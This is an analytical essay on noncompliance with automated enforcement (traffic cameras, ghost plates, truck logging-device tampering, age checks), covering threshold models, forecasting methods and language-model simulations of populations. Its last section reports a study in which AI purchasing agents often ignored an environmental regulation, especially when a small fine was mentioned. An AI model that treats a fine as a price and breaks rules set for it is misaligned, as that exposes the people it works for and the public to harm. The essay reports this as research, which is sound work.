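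Local votes in the United States suggest that opposition to traffic cameras extends beyond a vocal minority. In 2010, 53 per cent of voters in Houston voted to remove the city's red-light cameras, and in 2014 more than three-quarters in Cleveland voted to restrict traffic cameras. But in a 2011 survey by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, two-thirds of drivers in 14 large cities with red-light cameras supported them. If two-thirds of a city's residents support cameras, opponents can win only by turning out at more than twice the rate of supporters. Such a gap is unlikely in a general election, so some people who support cameras in surveys probably change their minds during a campaign.

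Opponents have an advantage in campaigns because drivers know how much a camera fined them but not whether it spared them a crash. That advantage was not enough in London, where Khan was re-elected in May 2024 against several candidates who opposed the expanded zone, though voters also considered housing, crime and party loyalty.

The Flock cancellations are harder to judge. Local officials made most of these decisions, and the residents who stay past midnight at a council meeting, as some did in Troy, New York, are not a random sample of the town. A survey would show whether most residents agree with them, if it asked about traffic fines and stored location data separately.

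## How noncompliance spreads through a population

The compliance model predicts each person's decision separately. Adding up those predictions can give a badly wrong total, because each violation changes the decision for everyone else. Drivers who see others speeding may conclude that speeding is normal and feel less obliged to obey the limit. Evasion software costs less per customer as more people buy it. Where officers enforce the rules, violators keep them busy, which makes other violators less likely to be caught.

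Suppose officers can fine 50 drivers a day on a certain road, at 200 each. If 100 drivers speed, each has a one-in-two chance of a fine, so the expected fine is 100. If 500 speed, the chance is one in ten and the expected fine is 20. With a camera that records every car, the chance of a fine doesn't fall as more people speed.

### Granovetter's threshold model

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) showed how much the number of people who join in can depend on details a survey would miss. A person's *threshold* is the number or share of other people who must do something before that person does it too. It reflects everything that affects the decision, including the risk of arrest, and applies only to one situation.

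Imagine 100 people in a square, each with a threshold, which is the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1. Those two bring in the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 riot. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would still break a window, but nobody would join a single rioter, so the riot would end there. This change would raise the average threshold only from 49.5 to 49.51.

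If *r* is the share of people acting now, and *F*(*r*) is the share whose thresholds are *r* or lower, then *F*(*r*) will act in the next period. The process stops when *F*(*r*) equals *r*. For example, suppose 5 per cent of a platform's users would break a rule whatever others did. Another 10 per cent would join once 5 per cent were breaking it, and another 25 per cent once 15 per cent were. The rest would join only once a majority were. The share breaking the rule would rise from 5 to 15 to 40 per cent and stop. A survey on the first day would find only 5 per cent willing to break the rule.

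Average attitudes therefore predict noncompliance poorly. Granovetter also modeled a crowd of 100 people whose thresholds followed a bell curve with an average of 25. The number of rioters rose slowly to about six as the standard deviation increased to about 12.2, then jumped to nearly 100. Chance also affects the outcome. If crowds of 100 form at random in a city where thresholds are spread evenly, just over half will produce one rioter or none, even though the city's overall mix of thresholds could produce a general riot. Two towns with identical attitudes to a new camera could likewise respond very differently.

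Noncompliance can also spread gradually. In *Exact Solution of Granovetter's Threshold Model for a Finite Population*, Fontanari (2026) worked out the exact odds for groups of any size that start with one instigator. With some distributions of thresholds, a small change takes a large population from almost no participation to almost full participation. But if enough people have very high thresholds, participation rises smoothly from zero. Many people would hardly ever break a given rule, so noncompliance may more often rise smoothly than jump.

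People can also only respond to violations they know about. Speeding is visible to other drivers, but a ghost plate looks normal and a neighbour's VPN is invisible. Hidden evasion should therefore spread less by example and more through advertising and word of mouth. If an enforcer publicises an inflated estimate, such as the claim that one in 15 British number plates defeats cameras, it may make evasion seem more common than it is.

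### Laws that depend on people reporting each other

Granovetter took thresholds as given. *Social Norms and the Enforcement of Laws* (Acemoglu and Jackson, 2014) argues that people are more willing to break a law when others do, partly because lawbreakers don't report each other. Its first example is duelling, which France banned in 1626. French officers still fought about 10,000 duels in the last 30 years of Louis XIV's reign. The authorities saw few of them, and potential witnesses often belonged to circles where duelling was normal.

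In the model, each person chooses a level of some behaviour, such as tax evasion, and then deals with a randomly chosen partner. People lose when their behaviour is far from what they prefer or from their partner's. A law caps the behaviour. The authority detects a violation itself with probability η. Otherwise the partner can report it, but only law-abiding partners do, because an investigation would examine both people. A violator who is caught pays a fine and must reduce the behaviour to the cap. The law-abiding partner gains from this because the two then behave more alike.

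If a share *c* of people obey, a violator's chance of a penalty is η + (1 − η)*c*.

| Share who obey | Chance of a penalty if the authority detects 5% itself | Chance of a penalty if software detects 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 91% | 99% |
| 50% | 53% | 95% |
| 20% | 24% | 92% |

When the authority detects few violations itself, expectations about whether others will obey can be self-fulfilling. People who expect others to obey also expect violations to be reported, so they obey, while those who expect widespread lawbreaking expect few reports and break the law. The same law can therefore lead to widespread obedience or widespread lawbreaking, unless the fine is very large.

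A stricter law can increase lawbreaking. Obeying it means giving up more, so some people stop obeying. They also stop reporting others, which lowers the next person's risk of being caught. Acemoglu and Jackson find that in a large population where some people already break the law, slightly tightening the legal limit increases the number of lawbreakers. The people who still obey behave better, so average behaviour could improve or worsen.

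#### Sudden and gradual tightening

The pace at which a law changes matters because people formed their habits under the old law. Suppose a law caps the share of sales that firms may take in cash. An established firm takes 50 per cent and is allowed to continue, but a new partner wants to take 60. If the new cap is 20 per cent, reporting the partner would force it down to the cap and widen the gap between the two firms from 10 points to 30, so the established firm keeps quiet. If the new cap is 45 per cent, reporting would narrow the gap to 5 points, so the established firm has a reason to report.

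A sudden cut to 20 per cent would therefore bring hardly any reports, and the new generation of firms would ignore it. Some would obey later, but the population would settle into the outcome with the most lawbreaking. If the cap came down to 20 per cent in small steps instead, each generation would obey, its behaviour would become the norm for the next, and everyone would obey the final cap.

Acemoglu and Jackson prove this only for a special case, in which people care mainly about matching the previous generation and the authority detects little by itself. In a separate summary, they illustrate gradual change with smoking bans, which started in places such as restaurants and cinemas and later reached offices. This history fits the model, but it is weak evidence for it because people were also learning how harmful smoking is.

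### When software does the detecting

When software detects 90 per cent of violations, a violator's risk hardly depends on how many other people obey, as the last column of the table shows. Other people's violations then no longer protect a violator. The argument against sudden tightening requires η to be low, so it fails here. People might still resent a sudden change enough to feel less obliged to obey, but this model doesn't include that effect.

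Gradual tightening can still work without private reports. In the proof, a person loses at most *a* + (1 − *a*)ε² by obeying a new step, where *a* is the weight people put on their own preferences and ε is the size of the step, on a scale from 0 to 1. People obey if this loss is less than the expected fine. With *a* at 0.01 and an expected fine of 0.02, the authority can safely take steps of up to 0.10. If better detection raises the expected fine to 0.05, the steps can be twice as large.

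Software may also make a law stricter in practice without any change to its text. When reporting takes effort, people let small violations pass, and Acemoglu and Jackson show that this opens a gap between the written law and the law people enforce. A camera set to the exact speed limit closes that gap at once. An enforcer could instead tighten gradually by fining only the fastest drivers at first, then lowering the trigger speed in stages.

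Private reports become important again when people can buy evasion tools. If a tool cuts the chance of automatic detection from 0.9 to 0.1, the enforcer depends on reports from people who know about the evasion, and many of them may use the tool themselves and so be unlikely to report it. A parent who helped a child past an age check is also unlikely to report it.

Automated enforcement of one rule could also reduce reports about others. In a version of the model with two laws, people who break either one can't safely report anybody, so a very strict law on minor conduct weakens enforcement of a more important one. For example, a courier working through a rented account has a reason to avoid the police even after witnessing a robbery. This spillover can happen without resentment or loss of trust. It shouldn't apply to speeding, because reporting a burglary doesn't reveal the caller's past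 speeding.

Another result is that when violators deal with each other, more detection leaves fewer of them, but those who remain commit more serious violations because they now expect to meet more extreme partners. This could happen in an illegal trade or an online group, but there is little reason to expect it among drivers passing a camera, who don't deal with each other.

### Epstein's model of rebellion

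Epstein (2002), in *Modeling civil violence*, simulated open defiance instead of hidden lawbreaking. Simulated people and police officers move around a grid, and each person decides whether to rebel by comparing a grievance with a risk:

- Grievance is *G* = *H* × (1 − *L*). Hardship, *H*, varies from person to person between 0 and 1. The perceived legitimacy of the authorities, *L*, is the same for everyone.
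- Perceived risk is *N* = *R* × *P*, where *R* is the person's aversion to risk, also between 0 and 1, and *P* is their estimate of the chance of arrest.
- That estimate is *P* = 1 − e^(−2.3*C*/*A*), where *C* is the number of officers in view and *A* is the number of active rebels in view, including the person deciding.
- The person rebels if *G* − *N* is greater than 0.1.

Suppose someone has a hardship of 0.8 and a risk aversion of 0.5, legitimacy is 0.7, and two officers are in view. The person's grievance is hardship times one minus legitimacy, or 0.8 × (1 − 0.7) = 0.24.

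| Rebels in view, including this person | Estimated chance of arrest | Perceived risk | Grievance minus risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.49 | −0.25 | Stay quiet |
| 10 | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.06 | Stay quiet |
| 20 | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.14 | Rebel |

This person's opinions are the same in every row, and only the size of the crowd changes. If legitimacy were 0.9, the grievance would be 0.08 and the person would stay quiet even with no officers in sight.

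#### Why a sudden loss of legitimacy is more explosive

Epstein lowered legitimacy from 0.9 to 0.2 in steps of 0.01, and no large rebellion broke out. A single drop from 0.9 to 0.7 did cause one, although legitimacy fell much less in total.

The formula shows why. When legitimacy is 0.9, nobody's grievance exceeds 0.1, so nobody rebels. After a small drop to 0.89, only about one person in 2,000 would rebel alone with one officer in view, in a simulation of about 1,100 people. The police can arrest such people one by one before others join them. After a sudden drop to 0.7, about 7 per cent would rebel alone, so roughly 80 people rebel at once, and each makes rebellion safer for others.

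By this logic, a scandal that reveals thousands of false penalties in one day is more likely to cause open defiance than the same errors reported over several years. But the police in these two simulations jailed rebels permanently, which is how they prevented open rebellion during the slow decline in legitimacy. A driver who gets a fine can drive again the next day and tell others about it. Lemos (2016) extended the model so that events in the simulation also change legitimacy, which Epstein's model took as an input.

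An enforcer that adds cameras gradually and sees no protests shouldn't conclude that people approve of them. The population stays quiet during the slow decline, but its average grievance is 0.40 by the end, compared with 0.15 after the sudden drop that set off a rebellion.

In Epstein's model, gradual cuts in policing had a different effect from gradual losses of legitimacy. As Epstein removed officers, one more small cut eventually set off a large rebellion. The damage to French speed cameras was a rough real-world counterpart to these cuts. Drivers sped up only slightly, though speeding isn't rebellion.

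If camera software identifies violators with probability 0.9 however many there are, the perceived risk for the person in the table stays at 0.45 as the crowd grows. People who saw down the cameras still face less risk when more people take part, because only the police can arrest them.

### Estimating thresholds from data

Granovetter suggested inferring thresholds from the order in which people act. David Dozier tried this in 1977 with records of when women in 23 Korean villages adopted family planning. He used 18 villages to link thresholds to the women's characteristics, then predicted adoption in the other five. The model predicted far better than standard methods when the characteristics explained more than half of the variation in thresholds, with many predictions almost exactly right, but it did worse when they explained less. Granovetter cautions that these were not true forecasts,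 because some of the characteristics couldn't have been measured in advance.

Tanase, Algesheimer and Mariani (2024) explain in *Integrating behavioral experimental findings into dynamical models to inform social change interventions* that records of past behaviour don't show a person's exact threshold, the share of friends who must do something before that person will do it too. A driver who buys a ghost plate after 30 per cent of their friends have one might have a threshold of 10 per cent, passed months before they got round to ordering. If a driver never buys one, the record shows only that their threshold is higher than any share they experienced.

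*Behavioral Communities and the Atomic Structure of Networks* (2017) proposes a way to estimate a population's shared threshold, meaning the share of a person's friends who must adopt a behaviour before that person does too. The method compares the share of adopters among the friends of people who adopted the behaviour with the share among the friends of people who didn't. In a simulated network of 200 people with a threshold of 40 per cent, that figure roughly separated adopters from non-adopters. In real data, the same pattern could appear because people who like speeding choose friends who like it too.

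People may also respond to the same event without influencing one another, like pedestrians who all open umbrellas when it rains. The surge in British VPN use after the age checks began could have been a cascade, or many people could have reacted to the checks independently. The later decline in VPN use doesn't fit the simplest threshold model, in which nobody who joins ever leaves.

Tanase and colleagues avoid these problems with choice experiments. They asked about 300 people to choose between messaging apps and about 300 others to choose between energy policies, varying the features of each option and how many of the participant's friends or peers supported it. A person's threshold is their resistance to the option divided by the weight they give to other people's choices. If the resistance is 0.6 and the weight is 2, the threshold is 0.3, or 30 per cent of friends.

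Social influence could change the decision in 61 per cent of person-app pairings, compared with 20 per cent of person-policy pairings for the energy policies. Most people supported or opposed the example policy regardless of their peers, and Granovetter thought threshold models were of little interest in such cases. If attitudes to seatbelt cameras resemble attitudes to energy policy, adding up individual decisions may predict noncompliance quite well. The estimated thresholds predicted further choices better than random thresholds did, but that is an easy test to pass, and the choices were hypothetical.

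Researchers have measured how rule-following depends on other people's behavior. *Why people follow rules* reports asking participants whether they would wait at a simulated red light, depending on how many others did. Rule-breaking was contagious but stayed moderate because many people followed the rule unconditionally. *Group Identity and Peer Effects in Rule‐Following* (Bicchieri, Gächter and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that people broke rules more after seeing others break them. Similar experiments could present drivers with evasion tools that differ in price, risk and popularity.

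### Tests against real events

Neither Epstein nor Acemoglu and Jackson tested their models on real data. Epstein did not try to measure hardship or legitimacy, and Acemoglu and Jackson left empirical work to future research.

Later researchers have compared related models with real events. According to *An agent-based model of urban insurgence*, Fonoberova and colleagues built on Epstein's model and validated their version against crime data from 5,660 US cities. *Understanding the Dynamics of Violent Political Revolutions in an Agent-Based Framework* describes Dan Braha's model, which is based on social and communication networks and reproduced the distribution of real episodes of civil unrest. These results are encouraging, but different assumptions about individuals can produce the same overall pattern, so a model that matches crime totals across cities might still be wrong about what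 would happen if legitimacy fell.

The best evidence of contagion under automated enforcement comes from the Facebook study, where deleting one comment also reduced violations by other users in short threads. A violation that stays up can therefore lead to more. The study found no clear effect in longer threads, so it only weakly supports the idea that one violation could lead to others across a whole platform.

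## How to build a forecast, and how past forecasts have done

A prediction that people will resist a new rule is almost certain to come true, because somebody always does. A useful forecast specifies what somebody will measure, on what date, and how likely each result is. These steps produce one:

1. *Define the outcome and its measure.* The measure should not depend on the enforcement system, because a system that misses evasion can't count it either.
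2. *Divide the population by what it rejects*: the rule, the rule-maker, the machine or nothing.
3. *Estimate actual coverage and error rates*, from detection through to the penalty.
4. *Price the cheapest evasion*, including any penalty for using the tool.
5. *Choose comparison cases* from places that introduced something similar.
6. *State probabilities* for ranges of results.
7. *Name early signs and scoring dates* before the rule takes effect.

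### A driving charge in an imaginary city

Suppose a city plans to charge vehicles 5 a day to enter the centre on weekdays. Drivers pay online, AI cameras read their number plates, and the penalty for not paying is 60. Before the charge, 100,000 vehicles enter on a typical weekday. Most drivers oppose the plan. The figures in this example are invented, except those from real places.

The outcome is the share of unpaid entries in the twelfth month. The city measures it by sending observers to randomly chosen entry points to write down number plates, then checking the plates against its payment records. These observers also note each vehicle's make and colour, which helps to reveal cloned plates. Drivers who switch to the bus or go around the centre are obeying the rule, so they need a separate forecast.

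#### Coverage and the price of evasion

The chance that a driver who doesn't pay ends up with a penalty depends on several steps, and a supplier's advertised rate for reading plates covers only one. Suppose 95 per cent of vehicles pass a working camera, the software reads 95 per cent of those plates, the vehicle register leads to the right owner in 90 per cent of cases, and the city collects 85 per cent of penalties. Multiplying these gives a 69 per cent chance. A driver with no sense of duty gains from not paying only if the chance is below 5/60, or about 8 per cent, so 69 per cent is more than enough.

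If traffic falls by a fifth and the software matches one entry in 2,000 to the wrong vehicle, the city will send out 40 wrongful penalties a day, or about 10,000 a year. By Lando's reasoning about mistaken identity, these errors should hardly weaken deterrence, but they would give the campaign for repeal thousands of cases to publicize.

A ghost plate costs 30. A driver who enters on 200 days a year owes 1,000 in charges. If the plate leaves a 2 per cent chance of a penalty on each trip, the driver expects to pay 270 a year, including the plate, which is 730 less than the charges. At a 10 per cent chance, the driver expects to pay 1,230 and is better off paying the charges. The break-even point is again about 8 per cent. The city should therefore drive test vehicles with disguised plates past its cameras before the launch.

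#### The estimate

New York's cameras can read the great majority of plates, and in London the share of vehicles meeting the emission standard kept rising despite the attacks on cameras. These comparison cases suggest that most drivers in the imaginary city would pay.

A survey before the launch could supply the second column of the next table, but the other columns are judgements. The middle estimates include an allowance of 2 per cent of entries for drivers who forget to pay or don't know about the charge.

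| What drivers reject | Share of entries | Unpaid: low | Unpaid: middle | Unpaid: high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 45% | 2% | 3% | 5% |
| The charge | 35% | 4% | 8% | 18% |
| The city's right to impose it | 10% | 6% | 14% | 30% |
| Only the cameras | 10% | 2% | 4% | 8% |
| All drivers | 100% | 3% | 6% | 12% |

Changing one assumption at a time shows which ones matter most.

| Change to the middle estimate | Unpaid entries |
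|---|---|
| No change | 6% |
| A tenth of the cameras break | About 6% |
| Ten drivers in every hundred turn from accepting everything to rejecting the charge | 6.5% |
| Automatic payment halves the number who forget | 5% |
| Cameras get better at reading disguised plates, and three-quarters of evasion stops | 3% |
| Evasion doubles | 10% |

On these assumptions, the ease of evasion matters much more than a ten-point swing in opinion. The swing could still matter politically, since it might end the charge. Evasion could also double without any change in average attitudes, if enough drivers will evade once they see a few others do it.

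#### Probabilities, early signs and scoring

The city's forecast might give a 10 per cent chance that fewer than 3 per cent of entries are unpaid, a 40 per cent chance of 3 to 6 per cent, a 40 per cent chance of 6 to 12 per cent, and a 10 per cent chance of more than 12 per cent. It should also give a separate probability, say 20 per cent, that the city abolishes or suspends the charge within the year, in which case the payment forecast would no longer apply.

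The Brier score is a common way to score yes-or-no forecasts. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. A 20 per cent forecast that the charge will be abolished scores 0.04 if it survives and 0.64 if it is abolished. Someone who answers 50 per cent to every question always scores 0.25. One result reveals little about a forecaster's skill, so cities would need to publish and score many forecasts to judge it.

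The forecaster should also decide in advance how early evidence will change the estimate. For example, if a hand count after three months finds that more than 4 per cent of vehicles have plates disguised from the cameras, the middle estimate might rise from 6 to 9 per cent. If the count finds fewer than 1 per cent, the estimate might fall to 4 per cent. The price of ghost plates and the traffic on roads just outside the zone are also worth tracking.

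### The truck-logging rule

American truck drivers may drive for at most 11 hours within a 14-hour window. Many used to record their hours on paper, which made cheating easy. Since December 2017, most have had to use an electronic logging device, which records driving time from the engine, and inspectors check the records at the roadside.

Two years earlier, the federal trucking regulator, FMCSA, had forecast that the rule would improve compliance with the limits on hours and prevent 1,844 crashes, 562 injuries and 26 deaths a year (*Electronic Logging Devices and Hours of Service Supporting Documents*, 2015).

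The first part of the forecast seems to have been right. *Unintended responses to IT‐enabled monitoring* (Scott, Balthrop and Miller, 2021) examined how carriers responded. The three researchers explained in MHL News' *Did the ELD Mandate Reduce Accidents?* that independent owner-operators changed most. Inspectors found intentional violations of the hours rules in 10.6 per cent of these drivers' inspections before the ELD mandate, 8.0 per cent while enforcement was light, and 6.0 per cent after enforcement became strict in April 2018.

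The predicted fall in crashes did not happen. Owner-operators had 11.6 per cent more accidents a week in 2018 than in the same period of 2017, while large carriers, most of which already used the devices, had about as many as before. The full study, reported in the University of Arkansas' *New Research Questions Benefits of Federally Mandated Truck Monitoring Devices*, used eight large carriers as a comparison group. Carriers with a single truck had 43 per cent fewer hours violations but 26 per cent more violations for unsafe driving, such as speeding and following too closely.

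The likely explanation is displacement. Most of these drivers earn more when they cover more miles, so a limit on their hours gives them a reason to hurry. A driver who used to cover 660 miles in 12 hours at 55 miles an hour has to average 60 to do it in 11. The devices recorded hours but not dangerous driving. The researchers allowed for changes in freight volumes and the number of inspections, but their data ended in September 2018, so they couldn't tell whether drivers later slowed down.

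National death figures are a poor test of the forecast. Nearly 5,000 people a year were dying in crashes involving large trucks, so saving 26 lives would have reduced deaths by about 0.5 per cent. Elking (2022) found that the rule did not reduce road deaths, but such a small change would be hard to detect in a study of deaths. The trade publication FreightWaves reports that fatal truck crashes per mile rose by 5.4 per cent between 2016 and 2020, but that period includes the first year of the pandemic. The stronger evidence against the forecast is that crashes did not fall among the carriers whose compliance improved most.

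The financial case for the rule depended much less on safety. FMCSA expected benefits of about $3.0 billion a year, with $2.4 billion from reduced paperwork and $0.6 billion from fewer crashes, against costs of $1.8 billion. On those figures, the rule would have a net benefit of about $0.6 billion a year even if it prevented no crashes, but a large enough increase in crashes would erase that benefit.

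#### Why an earlier study was misleading

Before the rule, the regulator had compared trucks with and without electronic recorders at 11 carriers. The trade magazine Heavy Duty Trucking reported that the equipped trucks had an 11.7 per cent lower crash rate and a 53 per cent lower rate of hours-of-service driving violations. The regulator saw "a clear safety benefit" but acknowledged that the sample included disproportionately many larger fleets and might not represent the industry.

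The drivers most likely to respond badly were therefore underrepresented. A large company can reschedule a delivery or send another driver, but an owner-operator who runs out of hours loses the income. Pilot schemes often have this problem, because participants tend to be the organisations that find the rule easiest to follow. A pilot for the imaginary driving charge would have the same weakness if it relied on volunteers. The pilot would also be too short for sellers of ghost plates to respond.

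#### The evasion market that followed

Some evasion of the truck rule now happens through the logging devices. In November 2026 the regulator took 133 of them off its approved list, the most it had ever removed at once (Lockridge, 2026, *FMCSA Removes 100-plus ELDs From its Certified Device List*). The regulator alleged that some providers let carriers erase driving time by phoning a support line, and that others produced logs in which trucks travelled at up to 130 miles an hour, which made the driving time look shorter. Getting onto the list has been easy because manufacturers certify their own devices.

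Revoking a device's approval may not take its software off the market. Wilkens (2026), in *The Hidden Problem Behind FMCSA's ELD Revocations*, reports that dozens of registered electronic logging devices may run on the same few software platforms. A provider whose device loses its approval could then sell much the same product under another name.

The scale of the cheating is uncertain. During a three-day inspection drive in May 2026, inspectors took 146 drivers off the road for tampering in 53,271 driver inspections, or about 0.3 per cent, according to FleetOwner's *CVSA releases 2026 Roadcheck results highlighting vehicle and driver violations*. The best falsified logs look normal, so some of the improvement in recorded compliance since 2017 could be evasion that inspectors don't see.

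Lockridge (2026) reports in *ELD Tampering Associated With Higher Crash Rates and Out of Service Rates* that carriers that inspectors cited for tampering had an estimated crash rate 55.7 per cent higher than other carriers. Tampering may lead to tired drivers and more crashes, or careless companies may both tamper and crash more. A forecaster who evaluated the rule after its first nine months would have missed most of the market for tampering.

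### Congestion charges and age checks

Forecasts of how drivers respond to a charge have done better. Stockholm began charging drivers to enter the city in a 2006 trial, and traffic across the boundary fell by about a fifth. Jonas Eliasson and colleagues later found that the planners' traffic model had predicted the main changes in traffic well enough to guide the design of the scheme, although it badly underestimated how much queues would shorten.

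The planners had an easier task than the trucking regulator. They had data on how drivers choose between routes, times and buses when costs change, and they were predicting traffic itself. The trucking regulator had to predict what better compliance would do to crashes, so its forecast could fail even though compliance improved. Stockholm is a good guide to how many people in the imaginary city will stop driving into the centre, but a weaker guide to how many will buy ghost plates.

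Official statements before the age-check rules were harder to score. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said in 2024 that some children would find workarounds to the social media age limit. They did, but his statement would have been just as true if 2 per cent or 90 per cent of children had. In Britain, the government's impact assessment for its online safety law included a calculation of how far online harm would have to fall to justify the costs. That calculation helps governments decide whether a law is worth trying, but it doesn't predict how far harm will fall.

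A better Australian forecast would have given a range for the share of under-16s who would still have accounts after three months. It would also have given a separate probability that platforms would check the ages of existing users, since many children who kept their accounts said that nobody had asked about their age.

### Surveys, experts and the public

Drivers' answers about whether they will pay may not match what they do, because people's intentions change more easily than their behaviour. Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran pooled 47 experiments in 2006 and found that a change in intentions of 0.66 standard deviations led to a change in behaviour of only 0.36. Angry drivers may also threaten a boycott in the hope of stopping the charge. And ratings of an enforcer's fairness predicted only a small part of later rule-breaking on Twitter.

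Surveys are more useful for dividing the population into groups. A forecaster can use them to separate people who reject the charge from people who reject the cameras, and to ask each group how often they drive into the centre and whether they know where to buy a ghost plate. The forecaster can then estimate behaviour from comparison cases.

People may also be better at judging what influences others than at predicting their own conduct. *The People versus Behavioral Science* (Reinders Folmer, Kuiper and van Rooij, 2026) draws on a May 2021 survey of 3,326 Dutch adults. Participants rated how strongly 13 factors influenced compliance with pandemic distancing rules. They also described their own circumstances and how often they complied, which let the researchers calculate how closely each factor was related to compliance.

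The table shows seven of the factors, with the public's average rating converted to a scale from 0 to 1.

| Factor | Influence according to the public | Correlation with compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Practical ability to keep a distance | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Moral agreement with the rule | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| Seeing the virus as a threat | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Other people's compliance | 0.73 | 0.43 |
| General duty to obey the law | 0.70 | 0.35 |
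| Knowing about the rule | 0.74 | 0.16 |
| Likelihood of punishment | 0.57 | 0.06 |

Across all 13 factors, the public's ranking was close to the ranking by actual correlation (a rank correlation of 0.81). But participants thought nearly every factor mattered a lot, and they greatly overrated the importance of knowing the rule. The two columns use different scales, so the ranks are more informative than the gaps between the columns.

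The correlations also have weaknesses. Participants reported their own compliance, and the questions about ability covered the same nine situations as the questions about compliance, which probably inflated the highest correlation. Few participants expected punishment, so the lowest correlation is weak evidence of how people would respond to cameras that detect almost everyone.

The ranking was also an average over thousands of people, so it is weak evidence of how well any one person can judge. A city could therefore ask a large panel of residents which obstacles to paying matter most and average their answers, but it shouldn't use the panel to estimate how many people will pay.

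Experts can also be wrong about which measures will work. Reinders Folmer and colleagues cite a study in which both experts and the public failed to predict which honesty oaths would reduce simulated tax evasion most, although the experts came closer. Experts' judgement is probably most useful when they have seen the same kind of evasion before, as a police officer who has seized ghost plates has.

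### Simulated populations

Language models are a cheap alternative to surveys and pilots. A forecaster can describe thousands of imaginary drivers, prompt a model to predict how each would respond to the charge, and repeat this with a different penalty.

The most encouraging results come from predicting survey experiments. In 2024 Luke Hewitt and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate participants' answers in 70 American experiments. The predicted effects correlated at 0.85 with the real ones, and the model did just as well on unpublished studies it could not have seen in training. This suggests a simulation could help a city choose between versions of a penalty notice. But most of those experiments measured what people said, so a model that reproduces their answers will be wrong about their behavior when they don't act as they say.

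#### A game where punishment failed

Games with human players offer a test closer to enforcement. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) used a game in which four players each receive 20 tokens a round and decide how many to put in a shared pot. Each token in the pot gives every player 0.4 tokens, so the group gains when people contribute, but each person does better by keeping their own tokens.

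In the human experiments, letting players pay to punish one another raised contributions in the final round by about 12 tokens, from 3.0 to 15.2. When Teo ran the game with six sizes of Qwen 2.5, a family of open models, the option to punish lowered final contributions by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens. Some models punished the players who had contributed most. A forecaster relying on these agents would have wrongly predicted that letting people punish one another slightly reduces cooperation.

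These models are small and much older than the best available in late 2026, and the program that processed their answers sometimes recorded unreadable ones as no punishment. But more capable models won't necessarily imitate people better. Teo cites a study of a guessing game in which the winning strategy is to guess lower than everyone else expects. People guessed about 37 on average, while leading models guessed about 18, closer to what perfectly logical players would guess. If the drivers in a simulated city were also too logical, too few of them would forget to pay.

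Copies of the same agent also vary less than people do. Making a model's answers more random spreads them around one typical response, whereas people differ in lasting ways. Mixing models and settings raised the variety of Teo's agents from 0.109 with a single setting to 0.179, closer to the human level of 0.200. Too little variety would distort any threshold effects in the simulation.

#### Different models, different compliance

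The choice of model can change the result more than the choice of policy. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had twelve models act as a company's purchasing assistant. An environmental regulation applied to purchases over $1,000. The cheapest supplier with the required certificate charged $5,200, and the cheapest without it charged $2,800. Across different wordings and fines, the models' compliance ranged from 43.5 to 89.5 per cent.

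Some models obeyed less when the instructions mentioned a small fine that was unlikely to be imposed. When the regulation was worded as a command, Gemini 3 Flash complied every time without mention of the fine, but only 34 per cent of the time with it. Five of the twelve models still complied every time when the command came with the fine, although the paper's summary of its findings says that information about penalties reduced compliance in every model.

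The drop resembles the Haifa day-care result, where parents seemed to treat a fine for being late as a price they could pay instead of meeting an obligation. But the agents were working for a company and had not been asked to imitate people, so their behaviour is not evidence of how drivers would respond to a fine. They may have repeated a pattern from the many texts that discuss the Haifa study.

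The range across models is the more useful finding for a forecaster. Anyone who simulates the driving charge should run several models and report how much the predictions differ. The forecaster should first test the models on an earlier charge whose results could not have been in their training data, because a model trained on accounts of what happened in Stockholm may reproduce the answer instead of predicting it.
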